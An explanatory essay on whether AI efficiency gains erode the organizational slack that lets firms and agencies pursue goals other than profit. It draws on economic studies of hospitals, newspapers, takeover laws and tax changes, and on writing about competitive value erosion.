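# Does AI efficiency erode the organizational slack that shelters goals other than profit?

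## Slack, discretion and goals other than profit

Organizational slack is the resources or freedom an organization has beyond what it needs to survive against its rivals and keep its owners or backers. Economists and management scholars have debated it since the 1930s, mostly over whether it is waste or a useful reserve. Slack also lets a company do things it doesn't need to do to survive, such as paying above the going wage, keeping an old plant open or funding research that may never sell. One argument about artificial intelligence is that if firms and governments owe much of their slack to friction and human inefficiency, and AI removes both, it may remove that slack as well.

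In 1988 Delaware passed a law that made hostile takeovers (purchases of a company against its managers' wishes) much harder to finance. Thirty states passed laws of this kind between 1985 and 1991. *Enjoying the Quiet Life* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) compares factories in the same state whose parent companies have charters in different states, such as a New York factory with a Delaware parent and other New York factories with parents chartered elsewhere. Where a company is chartered has little to do with where its plants are, so the comparison separates the effect of the law from local economic conditions. Once managers had less reason to fear a takeover, white-collar wages rose by about 4 percent and production workers' wages by about 1 percent. Competition did not require these raises, and productivity in the protected firms fell.

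The public agency is a job-training center under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US federal law of 1982. Centers received bonuses based on how many of their trainees found work and at what wage, which gave them a reason to accept applicants who would have found jobs easily anyway. Heckman, Smith and Taber, in *The Effects of Performance Standards and Bureaucratic Preferences on Acceptance*, used data on everyone who applied to one center over two years and found that its caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants. This evidence comes from only one center, and Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that centers do respond to the standards behind the bonuses. The caseworkers had some freedom, within limits, to follow their own view of whom the program was for.

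Both cases involve a non-profit objective, which is any goal that an organization pursues even though this reduces its profit or competitive strength. For an agency, the reduction is in its budget or bonus. The term doesn't refer to the legal status of charities or imply that a goal is good, so it covers both helping people whom employers avoid and giving the vice president a fourth assistant.

Discretion is the range of goals that those in charge can choose among without losing their position or the organization. The economist Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, thought it depended chiefly on whether managers have urgent worries about earnings, and less on how closely the owners are watching. Under what he called effective competition, a firm that earns less than it could falls below the return that investors regard as normal. Its managers may care about training apprentices or supporting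 the opera, but they cannot put such goals ahead of profit for long.

Competitive selection holds them to this. Less competitive organizations shrink, fail or pass into other hands, while others grow or attract imitators. Machlup admitted a weakness in his account, which defined competition as effective when it keeps pushing profits down to the minimum that investors tolerate, and so identified it by its result. He therefore also looked for causes, and settled on two conditions that shelter a firm: no newcomers are likely to enter its field, and no existing rival is growing so fast that it must take the firm's customers. Anyone who says that AI tightens selection has to show that AI changes conditions like these.

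### Where slack comes from

Slack has several sources, and they respond differently when an organization becomes more efficient. The one closest to the argument about AI is X-inefficiency, the economist Harvey Leibenstein's name for the gap between what an organization spends to produce something and the least it could spend. *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (Leibenstein, 1966) starts with the puzzlingly small estimates economists had made of what monopolies and tariffs cost a country by steering resources to the wrong uses. Arnold Harberger put the American loss from monopoly at about a thirteenth of one percent of national income. But such estimates assume that every firm, whatever price it charges, makes its product as cheaply as it can.

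Leibenstein collected cases in which firms produced less than they could have with the labor and capital they had. A steel plant at Horndal in Sweden got no new investment and minimal maintenance, yet its output per hour of work rose by 2 percent a year. Two Egyptian refineries stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years labor productivity at one was nearly double that at the other, until new managers took over the less productive refinery and made large improvements with the same workforce. In Asia and the Middle East, advisers from the International Labour Organization changed factories' layouts, machine use and working methods without adding capital. Labor cost per unit fell by 50 percent in a Burmese operation that molded railroad brake shoes, by 31 percent in Thai locomotive maintenance and by 9 percent at a Malayan furniture maker. Years later, in *This Week's Citation Classic*,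 Leibenstein put this kind of loss, which he called X-inefficiency, at as much as thirty times the loss from misallocated resources.

His explanation was that people and firms neither work as hard nor search for better methods as well as they could. Employment contracts leave most of a job unspecified, managers do not know everything their machines and staff can do, and competing firms copy one another instead of experimenting. Effort and search therefore vary with pressure. The most telling evidence is that when the advisers returned to some Indian and Pakistani factories a year or more later, managers had gone back to the old methods. Those managers had already used the cheaper methods, so ignorance cannot fully explain why they dropped them.

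This evidence establishes that large X-inefficiency exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how common it is. Leibenstein's cases were mostly single firms, and he conceded that he had not shown them to be representative.

George Stigler attacked the idea of X-inefficiency in 1976. According to Leibenstein's *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978), Stigler held that it was an illusion and came down to ignorance. Stigler also complained that Leibenstein never asked where the "inefficient" resources went, a point that *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* takes up. For the question of goals, this complaint matters more than whether "inefficiency" was the right word. Someone who takes longer over a job than necessary may be resting, or may be doing it better than the customer pays for. If the extra cost buys something that somebody in the organization wants, cutting the cost cuts that thing too.

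A second source is payments to the organization's members. In a 1963 book on how firms make decisions, Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers whose goals conflict. Each group needs a certain payment to stay. Organizational slack, in their original and narrower sense, is the difference between the firm's resources and the payments needed to hold the coalition together. Suzuki, who studies slack and innovation, calls this perhaps the most neutral definition. Such slack can be wages above what would keep the workers, prices below what customers would accept, or dividends higher than shareholders insist on. An accountant may count the higher wages as excess cost, but the workers who receive them would probably not call them waste. Cyert and March thought slack useful because a firm can trim these extras in a bad year before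 anyone leaves.

The third source is rent, which is income above what keeps an organization and its capital in business. A patent, a famous brand or a market that newcomers find hard to enter can produce it, so even an efficient firm may have plenty. Machlup quotes Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in 1928 that competing producers must charge the equilibrium price "under penalty of economic death", while monopolists have a motive to charge their most profitable price but are not forced to. They can hold the price down for fear of bad publicity, pay for a research laboratory, or take it easy.

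That last option involves agency slack, the freedom that managers or staff have because owners or superiors cannot fully observe or direct them. John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. Oliver Williamson, who modeled managerial discretion in the 1960s, expected sheltered managers to spend on extra staff and perks for themselves. Managers who build empires make the firm bigger, while those who want a quiet life avoid hard decisions of every kind.

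Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this using takeover laws. Protected firms closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so their overall size did not change, and their return on capital fell by nearly 1 percent. This looks like managers choosing a quiet life. *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting*, their firm-level analysis, found that pay rose by 1 to 2 percent, or about $500 a year. Managers may have paid more because they cared about their workers or because they wanted to avoid conflict with them. Caring about workers is the more attractive goal, but both count as goals other than profit if they cost the firm money.

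The sources overlap because the terms describe different things. X-inefficiency and rent are amounts that one could find in a firm's accounts with good enough data. Agency slack concerns who gets to decide, and Cyert and March described where the money ends up. An overstaffed head office can be an example of three of them at once.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defines slack more broadly than economists do, as the absence of binding constraints on behavior. This covers time and attention as well as money, so a firm with a full bank account has little slack if a rival is about to launch the same product next week. His definition also fits agencies and governments, which may have no profit to measure. In optimization terms, slack means that the payoff is fairly flat around the best choice, so a somewhat worse choice lowers the payoff only a little. But a definition this wide is nearly a synonym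 for freedom, which is hard to quantify, so the narrower, monetary sense works better for an accounting example.

### Waste and room to choose

Suppose a firm takes in 100 and spends 95 on a product it could make for as little as 80, with both costs including the return that investors require. The firm has a rent of 5 and an X-inefficiency of 15. Its slack is the whole 20, as long as customers keep paying 100.

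Only some of the 15 is room to choose. Part of it is waste that no one chose and no one benefits from, such as a form that three departments fill in separately or a machine that stands idle because nobody updated the schedule. Another part is spending on goals that have no budget line. A foreman spends an hour a day teaching apprentices who may leave for a competitor, or an engineer makes a component last longer than any customer will notice. In the accounts, the foreman's hour and the idle machine look alike, since both raise cost above 80.

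*Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* divides a firm's cost into the minimum cost of its output, the cost of useful slack, and the cost of wasteful slack. Spending is wasteful if the firm could avoid it without reducing its output or any kind of slack. The paper also uses an older distinction between absorbed slack, which sits inside costs, and available slack, such as profit, which the firm has not yet committed to any use. If 9 of the 15 in the example are waste and 6 are unlabeled spending on goals, absorbed slack is 15 and available slack is 5.

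In practice, useful slack is hard to distinguish from waste. The paper applies its method to 597 Danish manufacturers, using their average figures for 2010 to 2015, with labor cost and depreciation as inputs and value added as output. Only six firms produced at minimum cost. Yet for the average firm, 98 percent of cost counted as necessary or useful. Random choices of inputs almost never gave an average that high, which is some evidence that firms choose their slack.

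But the test is generous. A firm passes in full if it uses at least as much of both inputs as the cheapest plan requires, whatever it does with the surplus, so a company with idle clerks and machines passes alongside one that trains apprentices. In total, 472 firms passed in full, compared with about 464 expected by chance. The method can identify excess that a firm could have bought more cheaply, but it cannot show whether the excess serves a goal or is just a bad habit.

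Regulators of electricity, gas and water networks face the same difficulty. They want the networks to spend less, but they fear that maintenance will suffer. If they make an allowance for maintenance, which is hard to measure, a badly run network can hide its waste there. Machlup listed the expenses that a comfortable firm's managers can choose to incur, including services to society, spending that gratifies the managers, and spending that achieves nothing except to save them effort. He offered the list as a guide to what a firm may have to cut when its profits decline. Any expense on it that current or future production does not require is exposed to cuts, whatever its merits.

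Now suppose the firm adopts AI systems that remove 10 of the 15, and that the cut falls on waste and unlabeled goals in proportion to their shares.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Minimum cost | 80 | 80 |
| Plain waste | 9 | 3 |
| Unlabeled spending on goals | 6 | 2 |
| Profit | 5 | 15 |

Profit triples, so the people at the top have more discretion and can pay for things they could not afford before. They could restore the 4 that the apprentices and the overbuilt parts lost and still have 11 left, more than twice the old profit. Total slack is still 20, but 10 of it has moved from the firm's costs to its profit, where someone can decide how to use it.

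The foreman, on the other hand, has lost. He never had to ask for his hour, because nobody could see it. Now he needs a budget line and a superior who will defend it against every other use of the 15. How much he and others like him lose depends on what the software finds. With only 9 of waste in the firm, a cut of 10 has to take at least 1 from the goals, and if it falls on them first it takes all 6. There is some reason to fear the second case, because a time log records an hour of teaching as an hour without output. A system that looks for low output per hour will flag that hour, while a form that three departments fill in might look like diligence.

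The example also shows that a wasteful firm can have little discretion. Suppose a second firm has the same revenue of 100 but costs of 100. It is more inefficient than the first and makes no profit, and its managers worry about the payroll. By Machlup's standard they have hardly any discretion. The 20 of excess cost is a reserve only if they can find it and cut it. Leibenstein noted that adversity often prompts firms to do this, using what they already know. If AI makes the excess easier to find, a firm like this one gains discretion it did not have before.

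AI might also lower the minimum cost, say from 80 to 70, by making possible a method that no firm had before. Slack would then rise to 30 at the same price, even if the firm wasted as much as before. So greater efficiency does not automatically shrink the room for other goals. Total slack has stayed the same or grown in every case so far because revenue has stayed at 100.

It need not stay there, and the gain need not stay with the managers. Leibenstein (1980), in *Microeconomics and the X-Efficiency Theory*, retells Eleanor Dulles's story of a New York hairnet factory around 1920, where she devised a scheme that offered workers 30 to 40 percent more in wages for 50 percent more output. Labor cost per hairnet fell by about a tenth, and the owner and workers shared the gain. The 10 in the example could go to staff or shareholders, or stay with managers as money for goals they choose. If rivals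 install the same software and cut their prices, customers will get it. The effect on the firm's goals depends on who gets the 10 and how long the firm holds it first.

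## The argument that efficiency leaves less room, step by step

If the firm in the example loses its 10 to customers or shareholders, it may end up with less room for other goals than it had before it bought the software. The worry about AI and slack is that this will happen to organizations in general. Spelled out, it consists of five claims:

1. Organizations have pursued goals that cost them some profit or competitive strength.
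2. They could do so because they had slack, and much of that slack came from friction and human inefficiency.
3. AI removes that friction.
4. Competitors or owners take the resulting gain, so those in charge do not keep it as discretion.
5. No other shelter, such as a protected market or a patient owner, replaces the lost slack.

Together they imply that the people who run organizations will have less discretion over goals than they had before automation.

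The easiest part of the argument to accept is that organizations pursue costly goals, as the factories with Delaware parent companies and the job-training center both did. But neither case shows that inefficiency made this possible. In the Delaware case a law did, and cheaper software would not change that law.

Now suppose the firm's rivals buy the same software, and the price falls from 100 to 90 as costs fall by 10. The firm spends 85 and still earns a profit of 5. Its unlabeled spending on goals has fallen from 6 to 2, so profit and that spending together have fallen from 11 to 7. The managers have lost room, but they could still spend another 5 a year on apprentices and stay in business.

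A stronger claim is that AI leaves firms no discretion. That would require the price to fall to 80, the least the product can cost, and stay there. Any spending on other goals would then push the firm below the return its investors require. This claim needs far more evidence, and someone can reject it while accepting that discretion will shrink.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) makes a similar distinction. A less competitive kind of creature can run out of resources and die out, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the world's wealth keeps falling. If the same happened to firms' share, every company with an apprentice school could keep it while most of the growth went to companies without one. No manager would have lost any discretion, but a smaller part of the economy would serve goals other than profit.

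### Where the claims come from

The oldest part of the argument is that markets weed out firms that stray from profit. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that this can happen even if nobody aims at profit, because firms that earn profits survive, whether through skill or luck, and others copy them. In a 1953 essay on method, Milton Friedman used a similar point to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that a firm that behaves very differently tends to lose resources and lasts only if somebody supplies more from outside. Both men were defending a way of doing economics and were not concerned with the loss of goals other than profit.

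Alchian's version leaves firms more room. In his account, a firm survives by making a positive profit, which may be well below the maximum. He compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. If every firm in an industry is equally wasteful, none has much to fear from the others.

Bostrom warned of two ways selection could go wrong. In one, "uploads", human minds running as software, buy arithmetic, then language and finally decision-making from specialist modules. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out over time. In the other, the winners work without pause at dull tasks, and play and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

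People can live otherwise today, he thought, because human nature has not yet adapted to its circumstances. The economy has long grown faster than the population, partly because people want few children and partly because children take years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves immediately, and average income would then fall toward subsistence. In this argument, slow population growth gives people room to live otherwise, much as friction in a firm leaves room for goals other than profit.

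In a 2009 essay, the economist Robin Hanson called the present a "dream time." He thought that rich people have buffers of wealth that let them act on false beliefs and still live long and happily, and that our distant descendants will be poorer and more strictly adapted to their circumstances. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* reprints a passage in which he predicts that these descendants will remember vast spending on medicine that did not make people healthier and education that did not make them more productive. Hanson's buffer comes from wealth and has little to do with inefficiency. Much of what he saw it paying for was delusion, so slack does not shelter only noble causes.

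In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) tied these ideas to technology in general. He used Moloch, a god of child sacrifice who appears in an Allen Ginsberg poem, as a name for contests in which each competitor gives up something of value to get ahead. Once all of them have done so, none has gained an advantage, and the thing they gave up is gone. One of his examples is an island of rats who begin with plenty of food and spend their leisure on art. When the population reaches the island's limit, a sect that gives up art to look for food loses fewer of its young, and after some generations no rat makes art.

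He then asked why the world is not already like this and found four restraints on competition, each of which he expected technology to weaken.

| Restraint | How it works | How technology weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Excess resources | Competitors with plenty to spare can afford art and philosophy | Agents that copy themselves quickly use up the surplus |
| Physical limits | Even a cruel slave owner has to feed and rest his slaves | Drugs and tracking devices, and finally robots that need no rest |
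| The need to satisfy people | A coffee plantation has to keep its customers and its pickers | Robots pick the coffee, and people without wages are no longer customers |
| Coordination | Laws, unions and customs forbid the sacrifice | Trade that no one can trace or stop, and eventually a superintelligence with most of the force |

Only the first two have much to do with slack. A plantation pays its pickers enough to stay because it would have no coffee without them, not because it has spare resources to be kind with. Coordination works differently again, by binding all the competitors at once so that none loses its position. The essay's argument about robots replacing pickers could therefore be right even if its argument about surplus were wrong. Alexander also acknowledged that technology can help people coordinate, though he did not expect this to be enough.

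Stuart Armstrong's reply, *Moloch*, pointed out that strong competition need not destroy everything else that people value. It depends on whether a competitor can make up for having none of one thing by having more of another. If candidates can win an election on appearance alone, competition will eliminate substance, but if winning takes a minimum of both, some substance will survive however hard they compete. He added that better information would help in cases like a plantation using a pesticide that makes its customers ill, because the story is easy to publicize. Both effects protect what voters and customers insist on, but not an apprentice school that no customer has heard of. Joe Carlsmith and Beren Millidge have since written about which goals can survive full competition.

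In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe made the idea more exact and called it "value erosion". He began with the fear that developers racing to build advanced AI would cut corners on safety, then generalized it to any human value that a competitor can trade for performance. He suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly.

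One reader objected that competition often improves safety, because people pay more for safe cars and baby products. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of buyers took them, so the company that left them out was giving customers what they wanted. Dafoe replied by narrowing the claim to the safety left over once a competitor has done everything for safety that helps it win. That is close to the definition of a non-profit objective, so erosion threatens only what competition does not already reward.

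In the same exchange he defined competitive pressure as the rate at which a competitor's chance of winning rises as it invests more in winning, while its rivals' investment stays the same. If p(x) is the chance of winning after an investment of x, the pressure is the derivative p′(x).

Suppose a firm is bidding for a contract worth 100 against an equally good rival, and moving one unit of resources from training apprentices to the bid raises its chance of winning from 50 to 53 percent. The move brings in 3 on average, so a manager has to value the training at more than 3 to leave the unit there. If the firm is far ahead, the same move might raise its chance from 95 to 95.2 percent and bring in only 0.2. In a lottery, the payoff is flat because moving the unit does not change the chance of winning, whatever the size of the prize. Mowshowitz makes the same connection starting from slack, describing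 it as a flat payoff.

On this definition, AI could raise or lower the pressure. If two rivals get the same tool and end up closely matched, both face high pressure. If one gets it early and pulls far ahead, both face less pressure, and the leader has room to pursue goals other than profit.

Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of a later Oxford handbook, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Once a state could strike back after any attack, further warheads added little, and China kept its arsenal under 300 for nearly six decades. Dafoe thought further gains in AI might keep bringing large advantages for much longer. But he also cites a finding that two contestants for a prize typically use up half of its value competing for it, a large loss that still leaves the other half.

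Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that the pressure spreads because a group that gains an advantage eventually forces the others to adopt the same methods or lose their resources to it.

The usual objection is that two centuries of fierce competition and new technology have left people richer and freer. Dafoe replies in the handbook chapter that earlier revolutions, such as farming, did not obviously improve people's lives. Industrialization did, perhaps because machines made workers more productive and states came to need educated and willing citizens. AI could end this if it mostly replaces workers. His reply may be right, but it concerns whether employers and states still need people rather than how much slack organizations have.

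### When organizations stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) focus on this need in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems run on human labor and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance on people matters more, although it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen the systems run without it.

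In the economy, the argument runs through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and about 60 percent of output has gone to labor for over a century. People can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If AI does that work and nothing redistributes the income, producers have less and less reason to care what people want. Strikes also lose force, since an employer can replace the strikers with AI.

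Competition drives this change. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at decisions about investment and supply, so a company that insists on close human oversight falls behind and may become uncompetitive. Investors will prefer firms whose AI workers can be copied for the price of computing power. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. And as firms and workers come to expect automation, they stop paying for training, which makes automation still more attractive. Competitors eventually displace the firms that resist.

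Such replacement can happen whether or not anyone changes their mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a selection effect, in which the least scrupulous companies or countries grow fastest, from a race to the bottom, in which the more conscientious ones lower their standards to keep up. Bostrom had expected something similar, with powers giving up costly activities before their rivals overran them. The difference matters a good deal for discretion, because a firm that drops its apprentice school in advance still has the money and could change course if the threat turned out to be exaggerated.

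The disempowerment argument and the slack argument both hold that those who resist are displaced, but otherwise they describe different kinds of protection. Where organizations rely on people, serving people is profitable, so a hard-headed employer offers decent wages to keep his staff. Slack instead lets an organization do things that are not profitable.

Either protection can fail while the other holds. Suppose a furniture trade uses AI only to plan the cutting and the deliveries. Every joiner keeps his job and every customer is human, but costs fall, competitors pass the savings on, and a workshop that taught apprentices on slow afternoons loses that time. Now suppose a monopolist replaces her whole staff with AI. She has lost her business reason to treat workers well, but she has more discretion than before and could choose to give all her former workers pensions.

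The slack argument could be right even if AI never replaced most human labor. It would also apply to executives, who could keep their jobs but have fewer goals to choose from. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to making this argument when they argue that AI systems may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. If an industry already rewards something harmful, the harm may be limited today partly because people pursue the reward half-heartedly.

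### Does the conclusion follow?

"Efficiency" can mean that costs fall for every firm, or that some firms gain an advantage over others. Alchian's loafing runners show why the difference matters. If they all speed up by the same amount, they still finish in the same order. The table shows the firm from the example in three cases where costs fall. In each case, the price falls by as much as rivals' costs do.

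| | Before | New method, same saving for all | Friction removed, same saving for all | Friction removed, rivals save more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Minimum cost | 80 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Plain waste | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Unlabeled spending on goals | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Profit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total slack | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

When competition passes the entire saving from a new production method on to customers, the firm has as much room for other goals as before. It ends up with less when the software removes spending that sheltered those goals, or when rivals save more than it does. So showing that competition passes AI's savings on to customers is not enough to prove that firms lose room. Much depends on whether those savings come from new methods or from existing slack.

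Lower costs do not reduce prices by themselves, either. Prices fall because a firm sees it can win customers by charging less, or because each firm fears that another will. If no firm can win customers this way, the firm keeps the 10 unless its owners want it.

Impatient owners can produce the same result without any competition. If the price stays at 100 and profit rises to 15, shareholders who insist on the additional 10 leave the managers with their old profit of 5 and only 2 of unlabeled spending on goals. Patient owners might let the managers keep the 10, or ask them to bring back the apprentice school. The argument would fail for a firm with such owner forbearance, meaning return that owners knowingly give up so the organization can pursue another goal.

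How long the gain lasts also matters. Alexander compared a time of plenty to a whale carcass on the seabed, which feeds the first arrivals well until others come and multiply. Competition might likewise erode the gain from a single AI saving. But if a firm keeps making new savings faster than rivals can copy the old ones, it could pay for its other goals out of a series of temporary gains.

Slack can also shrink without reducing managers' discretion. If software cuts costs by 10 at the inefficient firm described earlier, which makes no profit, and the price also falls by 10, the firm's slack halves but its managers are no more constrained than before. Only people who were using the excess, like the foreman, have something to lose.

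The claim that no other shelter will replace the lost slack is the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out every alternative. Bostrom came closest to a general argument for it. He gave three reasons why people's preferred way of life might disappear even if they could spend their own money to preserve it. Stronger competitors might take their property, their descendants might not share their values, and everyone might wait for someone else to pay for a good they all wanted. Taxing the competitors and subsidizing the way of life would solve this within one country, but that country would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would resume between countries.

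Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could stop the process. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a world government, a superintelligent machine or a moral code strong enough to enforce itself. Protecting a way of life forever against every possible competitor would require one, but an industry that wants to keep its apprentices for another twenty years can manage with much less, such as a national training law that also binds its rivals. Bostrom wrote that there was no strong reason either to assume that competition would lead to the outcomes he feared or to rule it out.

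## What happened to other goals when slack shrank

The argument's first two claims are that organizations pursued costly goals in the past and that slack let them do so. Researchers can test both against past cases. The most useful cases are those in which an outside event cut some organizations' slack more than that of similar ones, and researchers could track a costly goal before and after. Economists have found several such cases among hospitals, newspapers, banks and large companies.

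### When buyers began to shop around

American hospitals treat many uninsured people who cannot pay. They traditionally covered the cost by charging insured patients more than their own care cost. Insured patients had little reason to object, since in 1980 they paid on average only about 5 percent of a hospital bill themselves. State rules also kept insurers from steering them to cheaper hospitals.

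California lifted its rules in 1983, allowing insurers to set up preferred provider organizations (PPOs), which bargain with hospitals on behalf of many patients and charge members less for using the hospitals that give a discount. Within a decade, more than half of the state's privately insured employees could choose a PPO. Discounts to private payers were a steady share of hospital revenue until 1984, but that share grew by more than 900 percent by 1988.

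Some hospitals faced more pressure than others, and *The Effect of Price Shopping in Medical Markets* (Gruber, 1992) uses that difference to measure the effects of the pressure. An insurer can drop any one hospital in Los Angeles and lose few members, but if it drops the only hospital in a remote town, nobody there will join the plan. Gruber calculated how much competition each of 398 hospitals faced in 1982, based on where its patients lived and which other hospitals their neighbors used. He then compared how the hospitals changed between 1984 and 1988.

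Prices and uncompensated care (charity care plus unpaid bills) fell most where hospitals had the most rivals. A moderate increase in competition, of one standard deviation, reduced uncompensated care by 7.8 percent. Each additional dollar of discounts led to 53 cents less uncompensated care, valued at list prices. In the raw data the figure is only 23 cents, but Gruber thought this too low, because hospitals that give a lot of free care have higher charges, and insurers then demand larger discounts. He therefore based the 53-cent estimate only on the part of the discounts that local competition explained. Between 1982 and 1984, before PPOs had many members, hospitals with more rivals did not cut free care faster than others.

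Gruber estimated that by 1988 the discounts had left uncompensated care 36 percent below what hospitals would otherwise have provided. Uncompensated care still rose slightly as a share of revenue because the number of uninsured people was growing.

Gruber found that, among hospitals in the same part of the state, costs fell no faster in competitive areas. The discounts came out of the hospitals' markups, so hospitals lost rent but kept whatever X-inefficiency they had. The friction that had sheltered free care was on the buyers' side, because patients and insurers had not compared prices.

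A second change in the same years pushed hospitals to cut costs. Medicare, the federal insurance program for the elderly, had reimbursed hospitals for what they spent, but in October 1983 it began to pay a fixed sum per admission. Hospitals made up about 70 percent of the shortfall by cutting costs, and their free care for the uninsured did not fall. Gruber's explanation is that a PPO paying a discounted price still pays something for an extra day in bed, whereas under a fixed sum the hospital bears the full cost of that day. Some of the days cut for Medicare patients were probably waste, and others may have been care that the patients would have wanted.

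It is less certain that uninsured people went without treatment because of the PPOs. Gruber found no matching drop in their hospital admissions, a result he called disturbing. Emergency room visits fell in competitive areas, by 5.5 percent for the same step in competition, but emergency care could explain at most a third of the drop in free care. Hospitals may also have pursued unpaid bills harder, which would lower uncompensated care without turning anyone away.

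Most of these hospitals were nonprofits, so charitable status did not stop them from responding to price pressure. *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals* shows that when California changed the payments it offered hospitals, nonprofits surrounded by for-profit hospitals responded significantly more to the new incentive than nonprofits with few for-profit neighbors.

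Something similar happened to local newspapers, but in their case a technology removed the friction. People used to buy classified ads in the local paper to sell a sofa or rent out a room, and because the paper often had few rivals, it could charge high prices. Craigslist, a website that runs most such ads for free, took over much of this business as it spread from city to city. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) follows its arrival in US counties between 1995 and 2009. The study compares newspapers that had relied heavily on classified ads with those that had relied on them less, which separates the effect of Craigslist from the internet's other effects on newspapers at the time.

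The newspapers that had depended on classifieds cut more of their newsroom and management staff, especially editors who covered politics. These newspapers then printed less political news and lost readers, particularly those with a strong interest in politics. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, a separate study of the same event, shows that the more exposed newspapers also raised their subscription prices.

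Newspapers may have covered politics because it was profitable, not because they had a separate goal of public service. People who bought the paper for its city council coverage also saw the classified ads, which made those ads more valuable. Once Craigslist had taken the ads, each reader brought in less revenue, so even a publisher who cared only about profit would have cut reporters. The departure of politically interested readers fits this account, because it suggests that the coverage had been attracting customers. But a publisher who believed in public service would have lost the same revenue and might have made the same cuts, so the staffing figures cannot distinguish the two motives. In either case, people who placed classified ads had been funding political reporting without intending to, and they stopped when Craigslist gave them an alternative.

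### When generosity cost managers more

Owners can also restrain managers, even when competition hasn't changed. In 2003 the United States cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35 to 15 percent. *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (Cheng, Hong and Shue, 2013) used the cut to test whether managers support good causes partly because shareholders bear the cost.

Suppose a chief executive owns 5 percent of her company. Before the tax cut, giving $100 of its cash to a favorite cause instead of paying it out as dividends cost her $3.25 after tax. Afterwards it cost her $4.25, almost a third more, although the company's costs and competitors had not changed.

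The effect depends on the size of her stake. An executive who owns almost no shares bears almost none of a gift's cost either way. One with a very large stake was already bearing much of the cost, so she would have had few wasteful gifts left to cut. The largest cuts should therefore come from companies where insiders own a moderate share. This prediction is demanding because few other events of 2003 would have affected those companies but not the ones with very low or very high insider ownership.

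Cheng and colleagues measured generosity with ratings from KLD, a firm that scores companies on how they treat communities, employees and the environment, among other things. From 2003 to 2004, the ratings of companies with moderate insider ownership fell by 0.22 of a standard deviation more than those of companies with high ownership, and by 0.14 more than those of companies with low ownership. By the end of 2006, the gap with high-ownership companies had widened to 0.29 and the gap with low-ownership companies had narrowed to 0.10, so the comparison with low-ownership companies is weaker evidence.

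Another test used close shareholder votes on proposals to give owners more control over managers. When a vote ends near 50 percent, whether the proposal passes is largely chance. Companies where such a proposal barely passed improved their ratings more slowly that year than companies where one barely failed, by about a third of a standard deviation.

A vote that strengthens the owners reduces managers' discretion directly, while the tax cut left managers as free to give as before and only raised the price they paid for it. Both tests suggest that some of the giving served goals other than profit. Cheng and colleagues also report, in the version published in 2023, that the market value of the moderate-ownership companies rose relative to others. One would expect it to have fallen relative to others if the cuts in giving had mainly hit programs that won customers. Cheng and colleagues stress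 that this conclusion applies to the last dollar spent and that much of the rest may well have paid for itself.

Managers who like to give also seem to protect their freedom to do so. Masulis and Reza (2022) found that corporate giving discourages managers from raising money outside the company, especially by borrowing, because outside financing would bring more monitoring.

Cuts to the tax on profits had the opposite effect. Nanyang Technological University (2025) describes research on more than 2,800 US companies between 1992 and 2016, when states changed their corporate tax rates at different times. After a state cut its rate, companies did more for their employees, customers, communities and the environment. The effect was greatest among companies that paid a lot of tax or had trouble raising money elsewhere. Both results fit the slack argument. A lower dividend tax makes it more attractive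 to pay cash out, which should make companies pursue costly goals less, while a lower profit tax leaves them with more cash, which should make them pursue those goals more.

But when states raised the profit tax, companies did not cut back. This counts against the simple version of the argument, that other goals shrink as soon as the money does. An existing program has staff to run it and beneficiaries who would notice its absence, so it may outlast the slack that allowed it to start, at least for some years.

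### Old plants and men's pay

The takeover laws that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied had the reverse effect, giving managers more slack, which they used to raise pay and keep old plants open. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, used data on 10,960 companies from 1976 into the 1990s to test whether this depended on how much competition a firm faced.

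The effect of the laws depended almost entirely on competition. In industries with little competition, firms performed worse after a law passed, and their wages, overheads and input costs rose. Giroud and Mueller found no significant effect in competitive industries. Investors seem to have expected this. Around the first newspaper reports of the laws, share prices fell significantly in uncompetitive industries and hardly moved in competitive ones.

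Managers in competitive industries had the same legal protection but little room to use it. A manager has discretion only when both rivals and owners leave room for it. AI could therefore reduce discretion by increasing pressure from either one, but it would have little discretion to take away in industries where competition already leaves managers no room.

Whether the higher wages in sheltered firms are an attractive use of slack depends partly on who gets them. Until the mid-1970s, regulations kept American banks from entering new markets, and the states gradually lifted these rules over the next 25 years. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that bank employees' pay fell after a state deregulated. The banks had evidently been sharing with their staff some of the rent that the rules created.

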